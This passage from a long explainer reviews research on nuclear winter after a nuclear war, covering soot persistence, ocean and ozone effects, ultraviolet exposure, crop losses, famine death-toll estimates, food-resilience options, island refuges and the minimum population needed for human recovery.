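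In the preprint's public review, Alan Robock and an anonymous referee both found this explanation incomplete. Robock suspected that the hot soot had evaporated clouds, or that a weaker monsoon had produced fewer of them, as he and colleagues had found in simulations of a volcanic eruption. He asked for maps of the clouds and the soot's height. The anonymous referee noted that the loss of sunlight was at least twice as large as the gain in infrared radiation, so the warming needed some other cause, perhaps a change in the winds. The referee also doubted that three runs could show a real difference between 12 and 24 Tg. Cheung and colleagues posted replies in April 2026.

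The weak cooling in later years matters more for the size of a nuclear winter than the warm summer. Toon's group found about 2°C of global cooling from 16 Tg of soot, while the Canadian model produced about 0.6°C from 24 Tg. The Canadian model lost over two-thirds of its soot within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier studies. At most 2.0 Tg of soot was above about 15 km at any one time in its 12 Tg case, and 5.2 Tg in its 24 Tg case.

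The model may have removed the soot too quickly. Fresh soot repels water, but the model treats all soot as attracting water from the start, so rain washes it out too easily. The model also represents the stratosphere coarsely and is not built to follow soot rising much above 45 km. On the other hand, Cheung and colleagues point out that soot from a January war would get little sunlight to lift it, while the 150 Tg simulations began in May. A winter war might therefore cool the planet less, though Mills's group found that the season made little difference for 5 Tg released over India and Pakistan.

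### What happens to the ocean

The ocean would stay cold after the sky had cleared. In the 5 Tg simulation by Mills's group, the top 100 metres cooled by up to 0.6°C and remained colder than normal for at least a decade. The deep ocean was still cooling 25 years after the war. Arctic sea ice grew by 10 to 25 percent, peaking four to seven years after the war, and Antarctic sea ice grew by 20 to 75 percent, peaking after seven to fifteen years.

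In 2022, Cheryl Harrison and colleagues simulated larger wars, in six cases ranging from 5 to 150 Tg of smoke. Cooling made surface water denser, so it sank and mixed deeper than usual, carrying the cold to depths that sunlight cannot warm directly. After the smoke cleared, the ocean did not return to its old state in any of the six cases, but moved towards a new one with a thinner layer of warm water at the top. In the 150 Tg case, the surface took decades to recover and the deep ocean took hundreds of years.

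Harrison's group suggested that a very large soot injection could in effect start an ice age lasting a century or more. The National Academies, however, found no sign in simulations of up to 150 Tg of soot that growing ice and snow would reinforce the cooling enough to keep the planet cold for decades or centuries. The ocean can remain altered for centuries even if the land does not stay frozen.

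The best historical comparison is the start of the Little Ice Age. Arctic ice caps expanded quickly between 1275 and 1300, after a series of very large volcanic eruptions. In a simulation of those eruptions, sea ice spread, fresh water from it weakened the Atlantic current that carries heat north, and the Arctic side of the North Atlantic stayed about 0.75°C colder for nearly a century. Several eruptions over about fifty years caused this, so a single war might not. But the cooling was much milder than in the 150 Tg simulations, so it is hard to tell from this comparison whether a war would cool the region for as long.

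A war could also set off an El Niño. In normal years, the trade winds push warm surface water westward across the tropical Pacific, and cold water wells up in the east to replace it. During an El Niño, the winds weaken, less cold water rises and the eastern Pacific warms. Coupe, Samantha Stevenson and colleagues found in 2021 that every simulated war except the smallest caused an El Niño lasting several years, which they called a "Nuclear Niño". The smallest, the 5 Tg war, only weakened the trade winds for about two years. The rising water brings nutrients that make the eastern Pacific a major fishing ground, so a long El Niño would threaten a food survivors might turn to.

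All of these ocean results come from versions of the same NCAR climate model. The model represents the swirling currents that carry much of the ocean's heat with formulas tuned to today's ocean, and nobody has tested those formulas in a much colder one. The general result that the ocean cools and recovers slowly is fairly secure, because it follows from the ocean's large store of heat. The long El Niño and the permanent change in the deep water need checking with other models.

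### How a war would damage the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen whose molecules have three atoms instead of two. Ultraviolet light creates it in the stratosphere by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which join other oxygen molecules. When a single atom meets an ozone molecule, the two can react to form ordinary oxygen. This reaction runs faster in warmer air, so heating the stratosphere reduces the amount of ozone even if nothing else changes.

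Nitrogen oxides from the fireballs and fires speed up the loss of ozone. Nitric oxide reacts with ozone to form nitrogen dioxide and ordinary oxygen. The nitrogen dioxide then reacts with an oxygen atom to form nitric oxide again, so a small amount of nitric oxide can destroy a great deal of ozone.

In 1985 the US National Research Council estimated that a war of 6,500 megatons would destroy about 17 percent of the world's ozone within a year, mainly through nitrogen oxides. Later researchers added the heat from the smoke and found much larger losses. In 2021 Charles Bardeen and colleagues simulated the 15 years after a war, including the smoke's effect on the sunlight that drives ozone chemistry. In their simulation, a war that produced 5 Tg of smoke destroyed about 25 percent of the world's ozone, which took about 12 years to recover. With 150 Tg, the loss reached about 75 percent worldwide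 and 65 percent in the tropics.

Most of these studies treated the smoke as pure soot. Burning plastics and other city materials also release chlorine and bromine, which destroy ozone in cycles similar to nitric oxide's. In 2025, Simchan Yook and colleagues added both, along with reactions on particles of organic smoke. Ozone loss from a 5 Tg war rose to about 40 percent worldwide and more than 80 percent over the Arctic, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

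Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in a summary for a geosciences conference, compared wars at different latitudes. In their simulations, 5 Tg of soot from India and Pakistan destroyed about 12 percent of the world's ozone, about as much as 16 Tg from a war between the United States and Russia. Ozone damage therefore depends on where the soot is released as well as how much there is. Smoke from the tropics climbs higher, spreads further and stays longer because air in the tropical stratosphere rises, while air at higher latitudes sinks. Zhuo told New Scientist that upward transport was stronger in the tropical cases (Le Page 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*).

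The estimates for the same 5 Tg war are far apart.

| Simulation | War | Soot | Ozone lost worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, 2026 | India and Pakistan | 5 Tg | about 12% |
| Bardeen and colleagues, 2021 | India and Pakistan | 5 Tg | about 25% |
| Yook and colleagues, 2025 | India and Pakistan | 5 Tg | about 40% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 2026 | United States and Russia | 16 Tg | about 12% |
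| Bardeen and colleagues, 2021 | United States and Russia | 150 Tg | about 75% |

Wildfire smoke provides a check on the simulated ozone loss from the smaller war. About 1 Tg of smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–2020 destroyed 3 to 5 percent of the ozone over the southern mid-latitudes. By simple scaling, the National Academies consider a mid-latitude loss of 10 to 25 percent plausible for 5 Tg. That range is closer to the lower simulations than to Yook's, which had a loss of about 50 percent over the northern mid-latitudes. But smoke from a city would contain more soot than the Australian smoke, and probably more chlorine, so it could destroy more ozone per tonne.

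Leaving out organic matter could make simulations overestimate or underestimate ozone loss. Pure soot heats the upper stratosphere more than a mixture would, which exaggerates ozone loss there. But organic particles provide surfaces for reactions that destroy ozone lower down, and the pure-soot simulations omit these reactions. The National Academies want laboratory measurements of them, like the ones that helped explain the Antarctic ozone hole.

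### Ultraviolet light and human health

Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light through, but soot in the stratosphere blocks it, so the net effect depends on the size of the war. After a 5 Tg war, there is too little soot to make up for the lost ozone, and ultraviolet-B, the part that causes most sunburn, rises within the first year. The global average peaks in the second year, at about 20 percent above normal in Bardeen's simulation and up to 55 percent in Yook's.

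After a 150 Tg war, ultraviolet-B falls by about 90 percent within six months. As the soot clears, the damaged ozone layer lets more ultraviolet-B through, and by the eighth and ninth years it is about 40 percent above normal, according to Xu and colleagues. The National Academies give an increase of 10 to 20 percent for the same simulation, perhaps because they averaged it differently. The ultraviolet index, which measures how quickly sunlight burns skin, would exceed 35 in the tropics for several years. The World Health Organization classifies 11 or higher as extreme.

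Xu and colleagues estimated how soon people would burn by dividing the smallest dose that reddens skin by the strength of the ultraviolet-B. For white skin that burns easily, that dose is about 325 joules per square metre. Reaching it takes about 12 minutes at Yook's normal global average of about 0.44 watts per square metre, and 8 minutes at the post-war peak of 0.68 watts. These are averages over many places and times of day, so people would burn faster at noon in summer and more slowly in winter.

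They also estimated that the 5 Tg war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra skin cancer deaths worldwide in the first 10 to 15 years and about 21,000 to 75,000 over a century. The deaths continue for decades because skin damage from a few bad years raises a person's risk for life. Skin cancer killed about 72,000 people in 2000. At that rate, the highest estimate would add about 1 percent to the century's total.

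The 150 Tg war caused about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths in the first 15 years, because soot shielded people during the first six. This result has little practical meaning, because the calculation holds the world's population at its 2000 level and leaves out deaths from the war and famine and changes in how much time people spend outdoors. The paper is more useful as evidence that sunburn and skin cancer would be minor causes of death in either war.

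Xu and colleagues did not estimate the damage to other living things, which could matter more. Strong ultraviolet light can harm crops and slow the growth of the algae that feed most sea life. After a full-scale war, ultraviolet light would peak as the sky cleared and the land began to warm, when survivors would be trying to bring in their first good harvests.

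## How many people would starve?

Estimates of how many people would starve after the same full-scale war range from almost none to more than five billion. The highest and lowest estimates are based on the same forecasts of cold and crop losses, but on different assumptions about whether countries would keep trading food and how quickly people could find other things to eat.

### Why a few degrees can ruin a harvest

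Crops need warmth to ripen as well as light to grow. Agronomists measure this warmth in degree-days, adding up how far each day's average temperature exceeds the minimum at which the plant develops. For maize the minimum is about 10°C. A variety that needs 1,400 degree-days would ripen in 140 days at an average of 20°C, when each day contributes 10, but would take 175 days at 18°C, when each day contributes 8.

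Two degrees of cooling would therefore delay this harvest by five weeks. It would also shorten the frost-free season. Frost could then kill the plants before the grain had filled. Farmers in cool regions have little time to spare, because they tend to plant the slowest-ripening variety that fits their season, which usually yields the most.

Cold does the most damage, but dimmer light and drier weather add to it. *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security* (Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues, 2020) tested changes in the weather one at a time in models of maize after a war that produces 5 Tg of soot. Cooling alone cut the world maize harvest by 5.0 percent, weaker sunlight by 3.7 percent, lower rainfall by 2.5 percent and reduced infrared radiation from the sky by 0.9 percent. All four together cut it by 12.1 percent, the sum of the separate losses.

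The same cooling does much less harm in the tropics, where crops have more warmth than they need, and some models show higher yields there. Beyond 30 degrees north, yields in many places fell by more than 30 percent.

### What a small war would do to the food supply

Jägermeyr's group used two sets of climate simulations of the usual scenario, a war between India and Pakistan that puts 5 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. In the simulations, land cooled by an average of 1.8°C over the first five years, while rainfall fell by 8 percent and sunlight by 5 percent. The group applied the simulated changes to weather records from 1981 to 2009 and fed the results into six crop models. It left out India and Pakistan, where the war itself would disrupt farming.

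| Crop | Average loss over five years | Spread among crop models |
|---|---|---|
| Soybean | 17% | ±2 points |
| Maize | 13% | ±1 point |
| Wheat | 11% | ±8 points |
| Rice | 3% | ±5 points |
| All four, by calories | 11% | ±3 points |

Rice lost least because most of it grows near the equator. Losses peaked in the fourth year, when the four crops together lost about 12 percent of their calories. The paper's abstract calls this four times the largest drop on record, but by the paper's own figures it was 2.7 times the record drop, which was 4.6 percent in 2012. If India and Pakistan also lost their entire harvests, the average loss would rise from 11 to 19 percent.

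The world could absorb one such year. Stocks of maize and wheat averaged about 20 percent of annual use between 2006 and 2008, enough for roughly ten weeks. In the group's trade model, countries first used their stocks, then adjusted their imports and exports, and then reduced consumption. Consumption fell by 1 percent in the first year. By the fourth year, 132 of 153 countries had run out of stocks and consumption was down by 13 percent.

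Poor countries that depend on imports suffered most. Somalia lost 92 percent of its wheat supply and Niger 63 percent, while the United States, Brazil and Argentina lost less than 3 percent of their maize and wheat because they could keep what they normally export. About 1.3 billion people lived in countries where supplies fell by more than a fifth. The model overstates the shortage somewhat because it doesn't account for people replacing one grain with another. Jägermeyr and colleagues did not estimate how many people would die.

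### Death tolls from 5 to 150 Tg

Most headlines about nuclear famine draw on estimates that Lili Xia of Rutgers University, Robock and colleagues published in *Nature Food* in August 2022. They used NCAR's climate model to simulate the climate after six hypothetical wars, and its land model to calculate how much maize, rice, soybean and spring wheat each country could grow. They also estimated the effects on pasture and sea fishing, according to Rutgers' *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*.

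At 5 Tg of soot, calorie production fell by 7 percent over the first five years. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reported that it fell by up to 50 percent at 47 Tg and by 90 percent at 150 Tg, where the low point came three to four years after the war.

Xia's group then estimated how many people each country could keep alive on the food it produced. It set the survival ration at an average of 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough for underweight people to maintain normal physical activity. A country with 1,400 kilocalories a day per inhabitant could give the full ration to 73 percent of its people. The group assumed that the other 27 percent would get no food and die.

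| Soot | City strikes | Killed by the explosions | Without food at the end of year 2 | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
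| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

Headlines reported more than 5 billion deaths for a war between the United States and Russia and more than 2 billion for one between India and Pakistan, but the second figure applies only to the two largest India–Pakistan wars in the table. The study used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. Deaths in the US–Russia war were about 80 percent of that, and the same share of today's population would be about 6.5 billion people, although harvests have also grown since then.

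After a war that produced 150 Tg of soot, more than 90 percent of the people in the United States, Russia and China would starve. Argentina, Australia and New Zealand could still feed their own people, because they normally export a lot of food and the surrounding ocean would moderate the cold. France would do relatively well after the smaller wars because it also exports a lot of food. Fish could not make up for the lost food, because dim light would slow the growth of the algae at the base of the marine food web and many stocks are already overfished.

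The study's smallest case does not support Robock's claim, at the study's release, that a nuclear war of any size would destroy the world's food systems and kill billions. The death toll also depends as much on the soot estimates as on the crop models. The National Academies' regional scenario, with 20 city strikes, would produce less than 2 Tg of soot by the method Toon's group uses, and the famine would presumably be smaller than any in the table.

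### What the death tolls assume

Xia's group assumed that all international food trade would stop, that stored food would run out within months, and that farmers would keep planting the same crops. In the main case, people ate half of the crops now fed to livestock, and the rest kept some animals alive. Changing these assumptions can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the size of the war.

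If people also ate everything that households now throw away, the toll at 150 Tg would fall only from 5.3 to 5.1 billion, saving some 260 million people. Even sharing food equally could not save most people, because nine-tenths of the calories would be gone. The assumptions matter much more at 47 Tg. If countries traded freely and shared food equally, people ate all the edible livestock feed, and households wasted nothing, the group calculates that about 2,000 kilocalories per person per day would remain in the worst year. That is just above the survival ration, so the toll could in principle fall from 2.5 billion to almost zero.

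Even without a war, ending trade would leave some countries short of food. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, modelled an end to food trade with harvests at their 2020 level. Even with rationing and less waste, the world could meet only 94 percent of its food needs. The missing 6 percent corresponds to roughly 470 million people, more than Xia's toll for the 5 Tg war. The two groups used different rations and data, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of the toll from the smallest war probably comes from the assumed end of trade.

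Other simplifications make the tolls too low. The estimates stop at the end of the second year, although harvests would stay poor for several more, and they leave out violence, migration, radioactive contamination, ultraviolet damage and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. Xia's group also modelled only spring wheat. In Jägermeyr's simulations, winter wheat, sown in autumn, lost about 13 percent, compared with 7 percent for spring wheat. Deepak Ray, a food security researcher at the University of Minnesota, pointed out when the study appeared that national totals do not show large differences in what each region grows and why.

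### Could people produce enough food anyway?

Rivers and several of his colleagues work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that develops and promotes foods people could produce without normal sunlight. They used a computer program to find the best month-by-month use of food for ten years after a 150 Tg war. The table shows the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month, according to their submitted manuscript. Each row adds a measure to those above it.

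| Measure | No food trade | Trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 15% | not stated |
| Less waste, and feed and biofuel crops redirected to people | 29% | 52% |
| Stored food saved for the coldest years | 37% | not stated |
| People fed before animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| New foods produced on a very large scale | 68% | 109% |

Rivers and colleagues estimated that 15 percent of people could be fed with no trade and no adaptation, close to the 19 percent that Xia's group found under similar assumptions. The agreement is weak confirmation, because Rivers and colleagues took their crop losses from Xia's study. But it shows that the two papers' very different conclusions come mostly from what they assume people do after the war.

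The new foods include potatoes, sugar beet, wheat and rapeseed, which tolerate cool weather. Farmers could move these crops to the tropics, where most of the remaining harvest would come from. Rivers and colleagues estimated that moving them would raise the harvest in the coldest year from 11 percent of normal to 17 percent. In the version with trade, the extra crops supply about 350 kilocalories per person per day, a sixth of the ration. In 2025, Simon Blouin and colleagues also concluded that moving crops could make up a substantial part of the loss.

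Seaweed grows quickly in cold, dim water. The plan limits it to a tenth of people's calories because too much would give them an unsafe amount of iodine. Even so, workers would have to add 2,100 square kilometres of seaweed farms every day, an area larger than Greater London. That would take about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, about 300 times the 2016 output. They would also have to dry the crop in cold, damp air.

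Greenhouses made of plastic sheeting could keep crops warm enough to ripen, though they would further dim the light. The plan includes 190 million hectares of them, about the area of Mexico.

Factories could make food where the ground had frozen. Paper mills could break down wood and straw into sugar, and bacteria in large tanks could turn natural gas into protein. These foods would help most outside the tropics, but they would need working industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States might feed itself with no outdoor crops and no trade. It uses the United States as its test case because probably few other countries could build such factories as fast.

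Adding any one of these foods to the no-trade case fed only another 2 to 6 percent of the population, and adding all of them fed another 17 percent. That still left about a third of humanity, some 2.5 billion people, without food. The model counts only calories, but *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets that people could make from such foods. Its calculations also assume 150 Tg of soot and depend on how well industry and trade keep working.

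Clearing new farmland could add more food, but the gain also depends on cooperation. *Expansion of cropland area during an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario* estimates that about 1.45 billion hectares would still be suitable for crops after 150 Tg of soot, nearly as much land as farmers cultivate today. The new fields could meet 34 percent of humanity's calorie needs by the end of the first year if countries shared land-clearing equipment worldwide, but only 9 percent if they traded none.

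Rivers and colleagues call their results a best case. They assume that governments spend $30 million to $300 million before the war on research and pilot plants, and that banks, currencies and factories keep working afterwards. Many people in Nigeria would starve in the first six months, before the new foods arrived, because the country has small food stocks and a late harvest. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that nothing in physics or current technology rules out feeding everyone. It doesn't estimate how likely people are to manage it.

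### Would trade survive?

Trade affects how many people would starve more than any single new food does, and Rivers and colleagues expect most trade to stop unless governments agree beforehand to keep it going. Several governments banned food exports during much smaller shocks, such as the rice crisis of 2007–2008, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Bans by a few large exporters could lead other countries to impose their own.

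Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, took the actual trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice in 2022 and cut each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest, rather than assuming full trade or none. In the third year after a 37 Tg war, most countries lost 50 to 100 percent of their food imports, because the main exporters are in the regions that cool the most. Nearly half of all countries moved to a different group of wheat trading partners.

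The model probably overestimates how much grain exporters would keep selling. Take a country that grows 100 tonnes of grain, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 30 percent, the model cuts exports to 21 tonnes and leaves 49 tonnes for people who used to eat 70. A real government would be more likely to keep all 70 tonnes. But the model is too pessimistic about importers, because it doesn't let them find new suppliers, and Australia or Argentina might still have grain to sell.

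The best evidence that governments can manage a severe shortage comes from the Second World War. Farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands switched from livestock and cash crops to staple foods, and governments quickly introduced rationing and price controls. The diet of the poorest people in Britain improved. But crops still grew normally, and Britain kept importing food.

### Fertiliser, power, water and money

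Modern farming depends on factories and fuel that a war could cut off. A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can damage power grids over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and without electricity, production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel would stop. Jehn and colleagues compared a worldwide industrial failure of this kind, after stocks had run out, with a 37 Tg nuclear winter. The typical country lost about the same share of its wheat yield in both cases. The industrial failure affected countries more evenly, so most lost 25 to 50 percent of their imports.

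After a nuclear war, farmers could face cold and darkness along with shortages of supplies such as fertiliser and diesel. Moersdorf and colleagues (2024), whose crop simulations Jehn's group used, found that losing these supplies could cut production by up to 70 percent. The combined loss would be smaller than the sum of the two, because crops stunted by cold and darkness have less use for fertiliser. But tropical farmers, whom every rescue plan relies on, would escape the worst of the cold and still run short of supplies.

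Cold could also disrupt water supplies and food imports. In 2026, Lamilla Cuellar and colleagues calculated how much deeper the ground would freeze after a nuclear war. They concluded that frost would probably disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere, because pipes that lie safely below today's frost line could freeze. People need that water to cook, stay healthy and run food factories. Other researchers think utilities could protect the supply if they took enough measures. Sea ice could close ports that are now open all year, including some on the Yellow Sea, when countries most needed to import food.

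Solar panels would produce less power under a dark sky. Importers also need working banks to pay exporters, and a 2025 study estimated that up to hundreds of billions of dollars in losses might spread through the financial system. Because these systems depend on one another, one failure could set off others. The National Academies also expect hoarding, disease and large movements of refugees.

No model covers everything that would affect the death toll. Rivers and colleagues left out damage to infrastructure, migration, continued fighting and economic collapse. They describe their results as an upper limit on how many people would survive the famine, especially without trade. The omitted factors could change the total more than the forecast crop losses.

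### Crops in dim light

Plant scientists have little direct evidence about how crops would grow in a nuclear winter. Jägermeyr's group found that maize yields fell linearly as local temperatures dropped by 1.5 to 4°C. Rivers and colleagues estimated that 150 Tg of soot would cool farmland by an average of 16°C, with 85 percent less sunlight and 68 percent less rain. Modellers calibrate their crop models on ordinary growing conditions, so they have to extrapolate far beyond those conditions for the largest war. Some of the models used for the small war also leave out direct frost damage, which would make their loss estimates too low.

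Soot would also scatter some of the remaining sunlight, and plants use scattered light more efficiently than direct light because it reaches their shaded leaves. This could offset part of the loss, but nobody knows how much.

Ultraviolet light would add to the damage, mostly after the soot had begun to clear. Shi and colleagues found in 2025 that it would reduce yields further, apparently only in the most severe wars. Xu and colleagues point out that it could injure the skin and eyes of livestock, and that few researchers have studied its effect on plants that are also short of warmth and light. Crops may react differently to combined stresses than to each one alone, so the effect is hard to predict from existing experiments.

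The model comparisons that the National Academies recommend would include crop models, six of which Jägermeyr's group has compared for the 5 Tg case. Finding an error that all the models share, however, takes experiments with real plants. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED are now growing crops in chambers that imitate the light of a nuclear winter. The next step would be field trials under a range of simulated conditions.

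## Could nuclear winter kill everyone?

The claim that nuclear winter could end the human species dates from December 1983, when the biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 other scientists, including Carl Sagan, published *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*. They concluded that humanity could shrink "to prehistoric levels or below" and that "extinction of the human species itself cannot be excluded".

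Their argument started from a large war followed by many months of freezing temperatures, near-darkness, and high doses of nuclear and ultraviolet radiation. Farms and wild ecosystems would produce very little for a year or more, at least in the Northern Hemisphere. Survivors would starve in the cold while absorbing near-lethal doses of radiation. The paper argued that human extinction would also require darkness and cold across the whole planet, according to *Could wildlife survive a nuclear winter*, an article that urged conservationists to join the nuclear debate.

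That winter, Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the death of every person on Earth "now seems possible". In *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, Sagan (1986) later called the biologists' statement "properly cautious" and stressed that they had not said extinction was guaranteed. "Cannot be excluded" is a weak claim that would be true even if the chance of extinction were one in a million.

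Researchers who expect a severe nuclear winter now mostly write about billions of deaths. Brian Toon still gives the whole population of the Earth as the upper end of the possible death toll. His 2026 lecture abstract for CISAC compares nuclear winter to the asteroid impact that wiped out about 75 percent of known species 66 million years ago, which he calls physically similar but more extreme. In the famine study by Xia, Robock and colleagues, however, Argentina, Australia and New Zealand could still feed their people after the largest war considered. Vilhelmsson and Baum, in *Public health and nuclear winter* (2023), describe a possible collapse of civilization but go no further, and they expect smaller wars to cause a relatively endurable winter.

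### From five billion deaths to eight billion

The famine study's estimate of more than five billion deaths can sound close to extinction. The table shows several death rates applied to today's population of about 8.2 billion.

| Share of people who die | Survivors | Population shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (roughly the famine study's worst case) | 1.6 billion | 5 |
| 99% | 82 million | 100 |
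| 99.99% | 820,000 | 10,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 1 million |

The worst famine projected in published studies would cut the population by a factor of five. Cutting it to a few thousand people would take a factor of about a million, and famine would become less deadly as the population fell. It would first kill people who depend on imports or live where nothing grows. The survivors would mostly live where there is more food per person, and each death would leave more stored food for the others.

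World stocks of maize and wheat would last everyone about ten weeks, a tenth of the population about two years, or a hundredth of it about nineteen years. In practice, people who later starved would eat much of the grain first, and some of it would burn or rot. But a small group that controlled a large store could live through the worst years without a harvest.

How long survivors would have to hold out depends on how quickly the soot fell out of the atmosphere. With soot lifetimes of four to eight years, which are within the published range, 12 to 43 Tg of an initial 150 Tg would still be aloft after ten years. In the famine study's simulations, farmland was darkest between the first and second years and driest around the fourth. Sunlight and rainfall took at least ten years to return to normal, so survivors would need a way to produce food during the recovery as well as stored food for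 its start.

Sagan cited two older figures from the SCOPE study for how many people the Earth could feed. If every country had to feed itself by its own farming, without imported fuel, fertiliser or seed, the planet could support about a tenth of its population at the time, or some hundreds of millions. If everyone had to live off wild plants and animals, it could support about 50 million. These figures account only for the loss of modern agriculture, so cold and darkness would lower them, perhaps a great deal. Either figure would mean an enormous loss of life, but both are thousands of times larger than the smallest population likely to recover.

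### Where food would still grow

The Southern Hemisphere would probably suffer less than the north. No country there has nuclear weapons, most of the soot would rise in the north, and the surrounding oceans would release stored heat. Boyd and Wilson, in *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, asked which island nations could still feed themselves. They reduced the food energy each country produced per person in 2013 by the losses in the famine study's models, then looked for countries that stayed above 2,200 kilocalories a day, enough for people to maintain their weight.

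Five of 38 island nations passed after 150 Tg of soot: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. The table gives the results for the two largest.

| | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Food produced per person per day before the war (kcal) | 12,938 | 9,569 |
| After 27 Tg of soot | 11,463 | 7,837 |
| After 150 Tg of soot | 9,483 | 4,000 |
| People fed per inhabitant after 150 Tg | 4.3 | 1.8 |
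| Extra people it could feed after 150 Tg | 85 million | 4.2 million |

By this estimate, Australia could feed about 110 million people and New Zealand about 9 million. The numbers come from a preprint, and peer review changed some of them, but the University of Otago named the same five countries when it announced the published study.

A country must distribute food as well as produce it. New Zealand exports mainly dairy products, which depend on daily milk collection and large factories. It moves nearly all its food by road, but it has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its diesel and other refined fuel. Boyd and Wilson think that without trade it could fall back to something like eighteenth-century farming.

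Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, calculated what New Zealand would have to plant to feed itself. A severe nuclear winter could cool the country by up to 5°C. A drop of 3°C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury, on the South Island, by about 40 days and might stop grain from ripening further south. The frost-resistant crops New Zealand now grows would supply only 29 percent of its population's food energy needs after 150 Tg of soot. If farmers planted mostly wheat, with some carrots, they could meet the full need on about 116,000 hectares in a normal climate. With yields down by 61 percent, they would need about 2.6 times as much land, or 297,000 hectares, which is just under half of the country's cropland.

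This plan also assumes fuel, fertiliser and seed. But the main pasture grasses survive frost, so sheep and cattle could keep grazing, and farmers could walk them to towns if trucks had no fuel. Losing industry would be a disaster for New Zealand, but people farmed there before diesel. Human extinction would require nearly all of those who tried to do so again to fail.

Places with little industry could matter as much to human survival as rich ones. In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of 152 documents on which regions could withstand global catastrophes, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) note that people in Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands might keep up traditional ways of life because they produce plenty of food. Boyd and Wilson estimate that both countries would still produce about 3,000 kilocalories per person per day with 150 Tg of soot in the atmosphere. Fishing communities might do worse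 because researchers expect catches to fall overall, though they could rise in parts of the tropics.

The review found that Australia was resilient to the widest range of catastrophes and that no place was resilient to all of them. It ranked countries partly by counting how often the literature named each one or implied that it would do well, so the ranking mostly reflects what a small group of researchers already believed. Australia could also be a target because it is a US ally with a joint intelligence base at Pine Gap, and desperate people or foreign forces might try to reach its food.

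*Islands as refuges* cites two analysts who concluded that most catastrophes are either too small to require refuges or too large for refuges to help. Nuclear winter may be an exception. It could kill most people but would ease within about a decade, so a refuge would have to keep people alive for years rather than centuries.

### How few people are enough?

A minimum viable population is the smallest population likely to survive for a given period. Conservation biologists' best-known guide is the 50/500 rule, which calls for an effective population size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep the ability to adapt in the long term. Effective population size measures how fast a group loses genetic variety and is usually much smaller than the number of individuals. Some biologists want to double both thresholds, according to *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective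 Population Size*, a study of otters.

*Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* reports that the effective size averaged about a tenth of the actual population across 102 species. A population would therefore need roughly 500 to 1,000 individuals in the short term and 5,000 to 10,000 in the long term. Another analysis, cited in the fish study, directly estimated the minimum viable size of 102 vertebrate populations and found a median of 5,816 adults. These figures are fairly close to the few thousand people that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, thinks could revive the human species.

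Much smaller groups sometimes recover, at least with outside help. *Inevitable fates?* examined animal species that conservationists had managed after their numbers became very small, and found that many were still recovering decades later. It presents this as a rebuttal of the idea that such species must die out soon, but acknowledges that genetic damage could appear long afterwards.

Small human populations can recover from severe losses, but many die out. About 75 percent of indigenous societies in the Brazilian Amazon died out after European colonization, according to *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*. Most of the surviving societies had lost over 80 percent of their people, but within a decade of peaceful contact most were growing by about 4 percent a year, fast enough to double in 18 years. The study put the minimum viable population at around 100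 people. However, these groups recovered in a warm climate where food grew, so survivors of a nuclear winter might not recover as well.

*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* simulated Neanderthal populations that started with between 50 and 5,000 individuals. In a test of inbreeding and chance alone, with the harm from inbreeding set at the levels found in modern humans, only the groups of 50 risked dying out. According to the paper, inbreeding, chance and Allee effects (the difficulties that very small groups have in finding mates and cooperating) might together have been enough to drive the Neanderthals extinct.

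A few thousand survivors could probably rebuild the population if they could feed themselves and were in contact with each other, but they would be in much more danger if they were scattered in isolated groups of thirty. No survey of potential refuges has estimated how survivors would be spread out after a famine, although this could matter more than the exact number needed for genetic diversity.

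### When several dangers act together

People would face other dangers besides hunger, and they could make one another worse. In 1986, for example, Sagan argued that cold, darkness and radiation would kill many birds but spare most insects, some of which carry disease. When the sky cleared, the insects would multiply because fewer birds would be left to eat them. Radiation would also have weakened people's immune systems, and hospitals and sewage systems would be in ruins, so he expected epidemics.

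Sagan also cited rough estimates that up to half the land in the northern mid-latitudes might receive radiation doses approaching 100 rads, enough to weaken the immune system. Arsenals were much larger then, so a war today would probably irradiate less land.

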